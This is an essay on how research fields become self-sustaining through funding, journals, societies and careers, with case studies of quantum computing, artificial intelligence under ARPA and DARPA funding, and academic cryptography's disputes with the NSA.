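# How technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining: journals, funding and community formation

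## What makes a research field self-sustaining

New research fields usually begin with a handful of people and one or two sources of money. Some acquire their own journals, conferences, degrees and jobs, and continue after the founders retire or the first funder loses interest. Others shrink back to a few enthusiasts. Sociologists of science have studied how this happens since the 1960s. Quantum computing, the attempt to build computers that operate on quantum-mechanical principles, is a convenient first case because it became self-sustaining in about three years.

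In 1993 quantum computing was almost entirely theoretical. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) describes its few algorithms, designed for a machine that nobody could build, as interesting in theory and largely impractical. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a quantum algorithm that splits a whole number into its prime factors in polynomial time, which means the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. Widely used methods of encryption depend on the difficulty of factoring, so a working quantum computer might break them.

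News of Shor's result reached people who had never worked on quantum information. Few physicists had known anything about the subject before then, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). E-mails about the result were circulating by late spring, and in August the NIST physicist Charles Clark held what he recalls as the first major workshop in the field. Artur Ekert, who attended the workshop, gave a talk that inspired two other theorists, Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, to propose in May 1995 that single ions could serve as quantum bits. According to TechTarget's *The history of quantum computing*, David Wineland and Christopher Monroe demonstrated a simple circuit of two quantum bits at NIST the same year. By 1996 parts of the US government regarded the technology as strategically important and were organising workshops and calling for research proposals.

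Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who compared the histories of ten technology fields, use these two dates to illustrate their definition. A field is self-sustaining, in their sense, when it can attract the money and expertise it needs without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They call the point at which a field first reaches that condition its establishment. The definition has three core elements:

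- an expectation of consistent funding from diverse sources;
- many research groups that regularly ask for money to work in the area;
- a clear identity, meaning a group of researchers who share goals and basic knowledge and agree on what the main problems are.

Each element protects against a different kind of collapse. A field with several funders can survive any single budget cut, and one with many groups applying for funding can survive the closure of its best laboratory. Identity matters because even a field with plenty of money and people can consist of groups that all treat the topic as a sideline and return to their home disciplines when the grants end. Respectability, size and money from several governments often accompany these elements, but Snodin and Kinniment do not count them as core.

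By this definition, quantum computing in 1993 was not yet self-sustaining, mainly because it had too little research and money. Theoretical physics institutes and other funders of basic science apparently paid for the research that existed. Snodin and Kinniment's second example, meat grown from cell cultures, shows the danger of a dominant funder more clearly. By 2010 the idea had received wide press coverage, but the Dutch government, a major funder for years, had recently cut its support. Snodin and Kinniment think the field could still have faded away at that point. They judge that it was self-sustaining by 2013, when about 30 laboratories were working on it and the first start-ups were running.

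These are judgements about what would have happened next, and Snodin and Kinniment present them as impressions. Counting papers or dollars can't settle them, and other people would choose different dates. The physicist Christopher Fuchs, whose correspondence is collected in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014), dates quantum computation "as a field" to Shor's algorithm, because outsiders then began to pay attention. That attention came in 1994, and organised funding followed about two years later. Computer scientists kept seeking more money after that, and *Theory of Quantum Computing and Communication* asked C-CR, a US body that funds computing research, to start a new programme for the theoretical side of the subject.

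### What institutions do for a career

Researchers take a personal risk when they move into a new field, and established disciplines discourage the move. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1969 that each discipline ranks its topics and that ambitious scholars work on the highly ranked ones, leaving topics at the margins neglected. Jacobs, in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, doubts that the ranking is so neat, since a discipline is a loose collection of specialties, and suggests that research funding may draw scholars toward the margins. Sociologists, for example, moved into the study of medicine and poverty when money for those subjects became available.

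Grants often bring people into a new field by paying for time, equipment and students before the field has jobs to offer. But grants run out after a few years, and a researcher whose only funder has lost interest has to find a topic that another funder will support.

Journals matter because hiring and promotion committees count publications. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers in a very young field scatter their papers across the journals of several older disciplines. These researchers may not even know of one another's work, and the referees at those journals apply their own discipline's priorities. A journal devoted to the new field has referees who know its problems and a name that committees can learn to recognise.

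Conferences spread results faster than journals, and they let a doctoral student meet the people who will later review her papers or offer her a job. The main use of a learned society is to keep both the conference and the journal going. It elects new officers when the old ones tire, whereas an informal committee tends to end when its founders lose energy. A dean in another department can also see from the society's prizes and fellowships that a candidate's peers think well of her.

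With degree programs, any university can teach what newcomers once learned by visiting a founder's laboratory. Permanent posts then allow graduates to stay in the field and train others.

A field that lacks grants, publication venues or academic posts loses people at a career stage that depends on which is missing. Without grants, hardly anyone can enter the field full-time. Without a suitable venue for publishing reviewed work, young researchers first apply for jobs with a publication record that hiring committees cannot assess. A lack of posts affects people latest and probably does the most harm, because the field has by then spent perhaps ten years training researchers who leave for industry or an older discipline just when they could have begun to supervise students.

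### From invisible college to specialty

A field starts as a set of acquaintances, before any of this machinery exists. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price called such a set an invisible college. In his 1963 description, quoted in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), up to about a hundred scientists send one another drafts well before publication and travel a circuit of research centres and summer schools, until within a few years everyone of note has worked with everyone else. They are more loyal to the group than to the institutions that employ them. Quantum information had something like this before Shor's factoring algorithm. Gilles Brassard, one of the inventors of quantum cryptography, regularly held "quantum information parties" in Montréal. According to a story in Fuchs's letters, Brassard joked at one of them about using quantum computers to factor numbers. When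 Shor's algorithm appeared a year later, a colleague assumed that Brassard was behind it.

The sociologist Diana Crane tested Price's idea in *Invisible Colleges* (1972), using publication records and questionnaires from 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. A few productive scientists in each area did much of the recruiting and linked separate groups of collaborators. Crane connected this to how a field grows. The literature tends to grow by a similar amount each year when researchers only read each other's papers, but when members recruit members, growth is proportional to the group's current size, so the curve is exponential at first and flattens later. Crane also thought these colleges fade along with the problem that brought them together.

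Crane (1989), in *How Scientists Communicate*, called the model "highly speculative" because it described change over time but rested on very limited data from a single point in time. Crane thought later studies mostly supported it. Harvey's objection is harder to answer. Harvey argues that writers on invisible colleges assume rapid growth requires one, then infer from rapid growth that one must exist, and that they say little about why such groups form or about contacts that led nowhere.

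Nicholas Mullins, a member of the small circle Price gathered at Yale, tried to describe what comes before and after the invisible college. His case in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972) is the phage group, the biologists who studied viruses that attack bacteria. Max Delbrück, a former physicist, had recognised in the early 1940s that these viruses were ideal for research on the gene. Edgar and Wood recount in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* that many later leaders of molecular biology passed through his group at the California Institute of Technology as students or postdoctoral fellows.

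Mullins distinguished four stages, which Harvey sets out in detail:

1. In the *normal stage*, two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may not be in touch, the topic is one of several they work on, and nobody is training students in it.
2. In the *network stage*, pairs and trios talk regularly, write together and begin to recruit. Without a research success at this point the process stops.
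3. In the *cluster stage*, the members know that they are a group and outsiders have a name for them. A typical cluster has three or more researchers with doctorates, along with some graduate students, at one or a few institutions. Only a few scientists in a field ever have graduate students, and those few usually do most of its research.
4. In the *specialty stage*, students have found positions elsewhere and several institutions train and recruit people into roles that belong to the specialty. Members no longer all know one another, and some of the early fellowship goes.

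Most research groups never become self-sustaining. Mullins thought a group needs a research programme, a place to train students, somebody with a talent for organising, and luck. His evidence is weak, since he generalised from the phage group with only a few unsystematic illustrations from elsewhere. Hackett and colleagues nevertheless describe much the same path as typical across the later literature. Scattered researchers form a dense network, then agree on problems and methods, and eventually establish associations, conferences and journals. They rarely go on to form a new discipline with its own departments. *Island Time* (Parker, 2025) returns to small theory groups of this kind.

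Lars Engwall and Tina Hedmo divide the process into three activities: creating, gathering and communicating. Quantum computing roughly followed that order, with Shor's algorithm first, then the workshop at NIST, then the papers that came out of it. But e-mails had spread Shor's result before the workshop, so the three activities seem to overlap rather than follow a strict sequence.

A specialty in Mullins's sense can still depend on one patron. Mullins did not try to explain how some groups get money and posts while others do not, and his stages leave out opposition from people who do not want the new field to exist.

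### Four propositions about success

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross drew on research on social movements to explain when a new line of work emerges, gains prestige and reaches some institutional stability. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from others in the intellectual community. The theory does not cover work that nobody resists, so some fields can become self-sustaining without having been movements. It consists of four propositions, which *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) quotes along with the process behind each.

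A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the main direction of their field. Breaking with the mainstream puts a researcher's reputation at risk, and senior researchers are best able to take that risk. For example, Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life, in opposition to the dominant sociologist Talcott Parsons. Evidence that most movements began among people with no standing and no senior ally would count against this claim.

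Movements succeed more often when their members can get jobs, money, prestige and chances to publish. According to a reader's notes on the article, *R5* (2023), a shortage of academic jobs helps a movement start by breeding dissent, but its members eventually need secure posts if it is to last. Repeated success by poor movements against rivals with plenty of money and posts would be evidence against the link between resources and success.

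A movement is more likely to succeed the more it can use settings where its members have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and graduate departments. Movements that spread just as well through print alone would be evidence against this.

*Framing.* Success depends on presenting the movement's ideas in a way that speaks to the concerns of people already in the field, including their sense of what kind of scholar they are. A movement that won over a field whose members still found its message alien would be a counterexample. This is the hardest of the four to test, because it is easy to assume that a message resonated just because the movement won. Shor's algorithm is also a difficult case for it, since the mathematical result seems to have drawn in outsiders with little help from presentation.

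All four are statements about likelihood, so no single history can refute them, and the cases that Frickel and Gross cite are illustrations. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* objects to the name "general theory" on similar grounds. It argues that Frickel and Gross list conditions that help or hinder a movement but say little about how particular institutions and networks produced a particular result. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel conceded part of this, describing the theory as still under development and asking for studies that compare movements across disciplines and countries.

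### Self-sustaining fields and poor work

Snodin and Kinniment's definition doesn't require a field's results to be true or useful. Frickel and Gross go further and treat the acceptance of ideas as the outcome of a social process, regardless of the ideas' merit. Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient" and gave climate change deniers as an example. They organised before climate scientists did and blocked policy despite having weaker evidence. Their effort was more a political campaign than a research field, but both rely on money, recruits and an appealing message.

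Crane used the term "schools" for scientific groups that gather disciples around a leader's system and reject outside criticism. A school that founds its own journal can bypass referees from other areas. The followers of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner seemed to Crane to have some of these traits. But a healthy young field also needs its own journal. Crane thought that knowledge needs some closure to accumulate, because a core of journals repeats the important ideas until the people working on them have heard them. Unlike an invisible college, a school has few members who also work, publish and take criticism elsewhere.

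## Artificial intelligence and its dependence on military funding

For most of its early history, artificial intelligence (AI) lacked the first element of Snodin and Kinniment's definition, steady money from diverse sources. From the 1960s to the 1990s, one US military agency paid for most American AI research. The field still acquired conferences, journals, degrees and permanent posts, and it kept most of them when the agency lost interest.

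### The Dartmouth workshop

In 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, believed that enough people were working on machine intelligence that they could make rapid progress if they spent a summer together. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, recounts how he and Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who created information theory, took the idea to the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation's officers had doubts, and one pressed for a wider range of participants. McCarthy and Shannon then brought in Marvin Minsky, another young mathematician, and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM.

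The four men's application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), described a two-month, ten-person study in the summer of 1956. The study was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four estimated the cost at $13,500, according to AIWS, an AI policy initiative. The foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, and the companies paid their own staff.

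The National Research Council thinks McCarthy would not have got the foundation's attention without Shannon. This partly fits Frickel and Gross's first proposition, because an eminent researcher lent his standing to a risky idea, although Shannon was hardly rebelling against a mainstream.

The workshop gave the subject a name and a shared aim and introduced researchers to one another, but it left the method open. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. They called their work "complex information processing". The workshop proposal also listed networks of artificial neurons, which most of the field later dropped. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, date AI's establishment to 1956 because the workshop connected the researchers and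 set their aims. That date looks early if judged by funding alone. IBM seemed a promising second funder until about 1960, when an internal report advised firmly against broad support for AI.

### ARPA's centres

The military had already funded some of the work discussed at Dartmouth. The Air Force had paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics graduate students.

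Funding for AI grew sharply after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office under J.C.R. Licklider, who saw AI as a key to better command-and-control systems. ARPA funded Project MAC, an MIT project on sharing one computer among many users, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI research with few specific objectives. This share, roughly $770,000 a year, was about a hundred times the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

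ARPA's managers funded people more than proposals. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes grants to well-connected groups without formal competitive review or any promise of particular results. Licklider had been on the MIT faculty before joining ARPA, and he later ran Project MAC at MIT before returning to ARPA for a second term. Haigh finds this rather cozy by modern standards but calls the agency's early record with new computing technologies spectacular.

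The grants funded posts and students at a few institutions. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon), where Newell and Simon had worked in a business school, ARPA's support helped AI and computing move into their own department. McCarthy moved to Stanford in 1963 and created an AI laboratory, which used a larger allocation in 1965 to upgrade its computers and start five team projects. The nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) opened a fourth centre in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

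ARPA defined AI so broadly that researchers could move between language, vision and theorem proving as their work required. The National Research Council thinks this made AI ideal for graduate education, and enrolments at the centres grew quickly. The graduates then took up posts and trained others. Herbert Simon's student Edward Feigenbaum became a professor at Stanford, and Feigenbaum's student Douglas Lenat taught at both Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

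The National Research Council has no doubt that ARPA's long support created AI as a discipline. It is less clear whether AI needed ARPA in particular. According to Haigh, military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s. The civilian National Science Foundation had no computer science directorate in the 1950s or 1960s. AI researchers needed large, expensive computers that few other funders could have paid for.

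### A small establishment

The sociologist James Fleck studied this arrangement in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982). In Fleck's account AI had an establishment in the social sense of the word: a small set of centres controlled the research money, supplied the people who filled new jobs, and set the standards for good work. (This is a different meaning from Snodin and Kinniment's, for whom establishment is a date.)

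Haigh notes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. His figures also show that at least six of the nine invited papers at the field's main international conference in 1977 came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy or people trained by Simon and his students. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky.

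This concentration is compatible with Fleck's argument but doesn't prove it. The centres had the best computers and many of the most able students, so they might have supplied most of the speakers and textbooks even if nobody had kept outsiders out.

AI's formal institutions developed only after ARPA had begun funding the field. Enthusiasts formed SIGART, a special interest group within the ACM, in 1966. The first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in 1969, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* began publication in 1970. By then ARPA had been supporting AI for about seven years, so researchers at the centres already had salaries, students and computers. They could manage without a conference or journal of their own because their main funder knew them personally. Refereed papers were more useful to lecturers elsewhere who had no contacts at ARPA.

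The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) followed in 1979. SIGART's chair, Lee Erman, explained that a special interest group was no longer enough because it needed the ACM's approval for its budget, new publications, conference sponsorship and dealings with outside bodies. AAAI eventually replaced SIGART as the community's main organization, with its own publications, conferences and awards.

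### The perceptron controversy

Neural networks are the clearest case of an approach that lost out inside the field. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt used US Navy money to build the Mark I Perceptron, a machine for recognising images. Its 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. The machine adjusted the weights until its outputs matched the training examples. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon favoured the rival symbolic approach, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules of logic.

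In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a perceptron with one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. For example, a single unit that fires when the total weight of its active inputs exceeds a threshold cannot detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The threshold cannot be negative, or the unit would fire with no input. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so the two together must exceed it as well, and the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Extra layers between input and output remove the problem, but researchers then needed a way to adjust several layers of weights at once.

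According to what the sociologist Mikel Olazaran calls the official history, Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that this reading won because symbolic AI had become an institution, with its own way of allocating resources and its own structure of authority. The proof concerned single-layer networks, so researchers could equally have taken it as a reason to look for a way to train networks with several layers. *History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) draws on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of "interpretative flexibility", the view that neither logic nor experiment can place a claim beyond challenge, so social factors have to explain why a dispute ends when it does. Olazaran points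 out that people rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

Haigh notes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that back-propagation, which later trained networks with several layers, needed vast amounts of data and computing power. Few researchers in the 1970s had either, so neural networks might have disappointed their funders no matter who controlled the grants. This rival explanation weakens the claim that institutional power held the approach back, but it doesn't contradict Olazaran's narrower point that the 1969 proofs did not by themselves justify giving up.

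The exclusion of neural networks extended to textbooks. The leading one of the period, by Patrick Winston of MIT, did not mention them, and Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences in her competing 1983 textbook. Researchers continued the work in engineering schools, where it was called pattern recognition, and later in psychology and cognitive science. These researchers did not depend on the AI centres for jobs or approval, and they revived the approach.

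### ARPA asks for results

Symbolic AI soon came under pressure too. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which managers then had to justify to the Defense Department and Congress. That same year, amid anger over Vietnam, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to basic research of direct use to the military. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. The agency added "Defense" to its name at about this time and became DARPA.

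The National Research Council found that DARPA funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, which were among the largest centres, hardly fell under Roberts, though managers asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. SRI had a harder time because it had committed heavily to robotics, and DARPA moved money out of that area.

A speech programme shows what the new terms meant in practice. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems for understanding continuous speech, with a target of 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest and may have beaten the target. But nobody had fully worked out beforehand how to test the systems, some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency dropped a planned second phase. IBM kept working on speech recognition and hired two Carnegie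 Mellon graduates, James and Janet Baker, who later founded the speech software company Dragon Systems. When DARPA returned to the subject in 1984, its managers agreed the tests with the researchers in advance.

Histories of AI often describe 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when the field lost both confidence and funding. Haigh thinks it never happened. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. IJCAI had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977. These figures are good evidence that interest kept growing, but joining a special interest group costs little, and many members worked in other fields. A laboratory could also lose its main grant while all its researchers remained SIGART members. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's next big programme,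 used the milder heading "AI Autumn" for their account of the 1970s.

### The Lighthill report

British AI researchers depended mostly on the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. The University of Edinburgh was by far their most important centre. In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a mathematician with no background in AI, about a review of the field. According to Lighthill's papers, the job took thirty-nine working days, for which he charged £491.40 (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*).

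Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. He approved of category A, advanced automation for practical tasks, and category C, the use of computers to study the brain. Category B was the bridge between them, which included building robots and was supposed to grow into a general science of machine intelligence. Lighthill thought it had achieved little and was unlikely to do better. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so quickly with the size of a problem that it cancels out any gain in computing power.

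The council published the survey with replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed that AI's main scientific value lay in explaining human thought, but wanted more emphasis on the mind's software than on its hardware. Donald Michie, who led the best-known Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and consulted too few specialists, especially abroad. McCarthy objected that most AI researchers would not recognise their own work in Lighthill's three categories. Yet Michie had drawn a very similar map for the same council in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge, and Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie's map, directly or indirectly.

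Historians differ over how independent Lighthill's review was. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls quite strong. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. But Agar also shows that Lighthill had held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He might well have reached the same verdict without prompting.

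Edinburgh's AI researchers also had few allies. Fleck, whom Agar quotes, said other departments were hostile because AI concentrated talent, attracted publicity and, above all, emphasised research while those departments carried heavy teaching loads. A passage from the period in Agar's notes mentions only one postgraduate course in AI in Britain, at Edinburgh.

The report's effects are disputed too. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because the university could reorganise the work while Michie moved to the sidelines. But Lighthill was defending his own record, and the month before, Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Edinburgh did continue to train researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks.

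The National Research Council says the report also raised questions about AI funding in the United States and led the Defense Department to set up its own review panel. The report can only have added to existing pressure, since Roberts's formal programme and the Mansfield Amendment came four years earlier.

### The boom of the 1980s

The next wave of funding came with expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules drawn from interviews with one. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a system called XCON to configure its computers, and said that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. Feigenbaum and others warned that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build more intelligent computers, would overtake American industry. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Program, planned at $1 billion over ten years.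 Britain launched its own programme, Alvey.

The table gives US federal spending on AI research in those years, in millions of dollars, from figures that the National Research Council reprints.

| Year | DARPA | Rest of Defense Department | Civilian agencies | Total | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 77.6 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 105.6 | 84% |
| 1986 | 179.0 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 252.0 | 86% |
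| 1988 | 187.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 274.0 | 84% |

Spending on AI grew more than two and a half times in four years. Civilian and military funding both grew, but the military share stayed the same, so AI was no less dependent on the Pentagon than before. Applied work rose from 58% of the total in 1984 to 69% in 1988, and about 60% of the Strategic Computing money went to industry.

At AAAI's 1984 meeting, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, the start-ups failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects because nobody would fund AI. McDermott said some people were calling this an "AI winter". Much of this came true. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned towards high-performance computing for science. Cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for the expensive machines that start-ups had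 sold to run LISP, McCarthy's programming language for AI. Companies that bought expert systems had to hire new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work.

Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Commercial failure had become a problem for research too. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, sees this pattern in AI's booms and busts generally. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

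### What carried AI through the lean years

Established academics mostly kept their posts. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many senior staff left for other areas, though few people have studied the history of computer science teaching. It was graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who suffered, because grants were harder to get.

These posts depended largely on teaching. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. The ACM's first model curriculum for the degree, in 1968, offered one AI course as an advanced elective. Its 1991 version made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every student should cover, with nine lecture hours. AI thus became a required subject just as its commercial market was collapsing. Universities needed people to teach it, so they had a reason to pay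 salaries regardless of DARPA's decisions. This probably did more for AI's survival than any research funder did.

AAAI gave researchers a place to argue about what to do next. *Whither AI*, a reflection on 1993–95 in the association's magazine, describes an effort to draw up a research agenda that the broadest range of AI researchers would endorse. Meanwhile, industry kept using AI techniques, often under other names. The number of AI-related US patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the rules on patenting algorithms explain some of the increase.

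The United States had several strong centres, a large computer industry and more than one public funder, so a researcher who lost a grant often had somewhere else to go. When ARPA's money for SRI's robot ran out, the SRI researcher Peter Hart turned to expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger and then co-founded a start-up. In 1973 British researchers had one main funder and one leading centre, and a single critical review could threaten both.

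By the early 1990s, AI teaching in Britain had a wider base. Haigh, who was then studying computer science at the University of Manchester, remembers a degree specialisation in AI, four AI faculty, and several postdocs and funded doctoral students, none of whom had a very large grant. The group's professor had been a student of Herbert Simon.

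## Academic cryptography and the intelligence agencies

While ARPA wanted more AI research than universities could have paid for themselves, the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted academics to publish less about codes. The NSA, founded in 1952, deciphers foreign communications and protects the American government's own. For most of its first 25 years it had little competition from universities or companies, but by 1988 academic cryptographers had annual conferences on two continents, a learned society and a journal.

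### Public-key cryptography

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key cryptography. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and keeps a second, secret key that decrypts them. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a shared secret.

Diffie and Hellman did not yet have a workable scheme of this kind. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, announced one in April 1977 and called it RSA after their initials. A user multiplies two large primes, publishes the product and works out the secret key from the primes. With the primes 3 and 11, the product is 33. If the public exponent is 3, a sender encrypts 4 by cubing it, dividing by 33 and sending the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the secret power 7, divides by 33 and gets back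 4 as the remainder. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the 7. But Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* in 1983 that splitting a random hundred-digit number was practically impossible with the methods of the time.

Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) account of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine draws on a now-public internal NSA history. The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret material, but it still regarded their technique as classified. By then the ideas were spreading quickly. Scientific American described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

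### The 1977 letter

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the rules on arms exports, which covered encryption devices and technical information about them. He gave only his home address, but reporters from Science found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it had tried to suppress research. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

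Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally publish. He added informally that the university would defend Hellman in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. The lawyer also advised against letting Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, because they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would harm a doctoral student more than a tenured professor. In the end the students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. At MIT, Rivest followed lawyers' advice to stop mailing out the RSA paper, then presented the work at Cornell and started mailing again.

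The government took no action. In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal memorandum that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required prior approval for privately developed cryptographic ideas (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). The memorandum was not binding, and the rules stayed in force.

The NSA had a stronger legal basis for demanding secrecy when researchers sought patents. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, at the agency's request, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. His chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the office withdrew the order in June 1978.

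### Who should pay for Adleman's research

The NSA had also tried to control the field's funding. According to Pierce, it claimed in 1975 that it alone had authority to fund research on codes, which would have made grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) illegal. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for this claim. In 1977 an NSF officer nevertheless agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but refused to accept negative recommendations without reasons. NSA staff had already read a grant application from Rivest, who used the grant to develop RSA. The agency's internal historian complained that the application was worded too generally for the reviewers to spot the threat.

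In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said publishing the probable results would seriously damage national security, and suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding. The NSF usually left a proposal to any agency that wanted the work for its own mission. It told Adleman it would pay for his research on number theory and chip design but not the cryptography.

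Adleman feared that the NSA would classify whatever it paid for. The agency was willing to fund him but had a direct interest in what he published, as AI companies now do when they pay for safety research. The dispute made the front page of The New York Times. It ended with an agreement at the White House that both the NSA and the National Science Foundation would fund cryptography, according to a panel of the computing society ACM (1994).

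The NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 on the new condition that he report any results that might need classification and, if the NSF wanted a review, hold them back for up to sixty days. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant. It thought a further obligation unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The two sides agreed on new wording, and Rivest got his money in September 1981.

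Pierce argues that the NSA had gained control of the NSF's cryptography funding by reviewing proposals. That seems too strong, because Adleman and Rivest both received NSF grants after the NSA had objected. But the agency kept trying. In a passage reproduced in the mailing-list post *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*, Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, says that the NSA tried to block his NSF award in 1996. The NSF manager refused and, annoyed by the request, told Rogaway about it. Inman also obtained a promise from the Office of Naval Research, another funder of the work behind RSA, to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Funders rarely have to explain a rejection, so nobody can say how many proposals failed because of the NSA's objections.

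### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman first wanted a law restricting publication, similar to the Atomic Energy Act, under which private research on nuclear weapons is secret from the start. Neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one. He then asked for talks with academics, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members were the NSA's general counsel and eight people from the academic side, most of them mathematicians and computer scientists.

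The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. Its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They also thought that researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. In early 1981 they recommended a trial with these terms:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
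- It would reply promptly and explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
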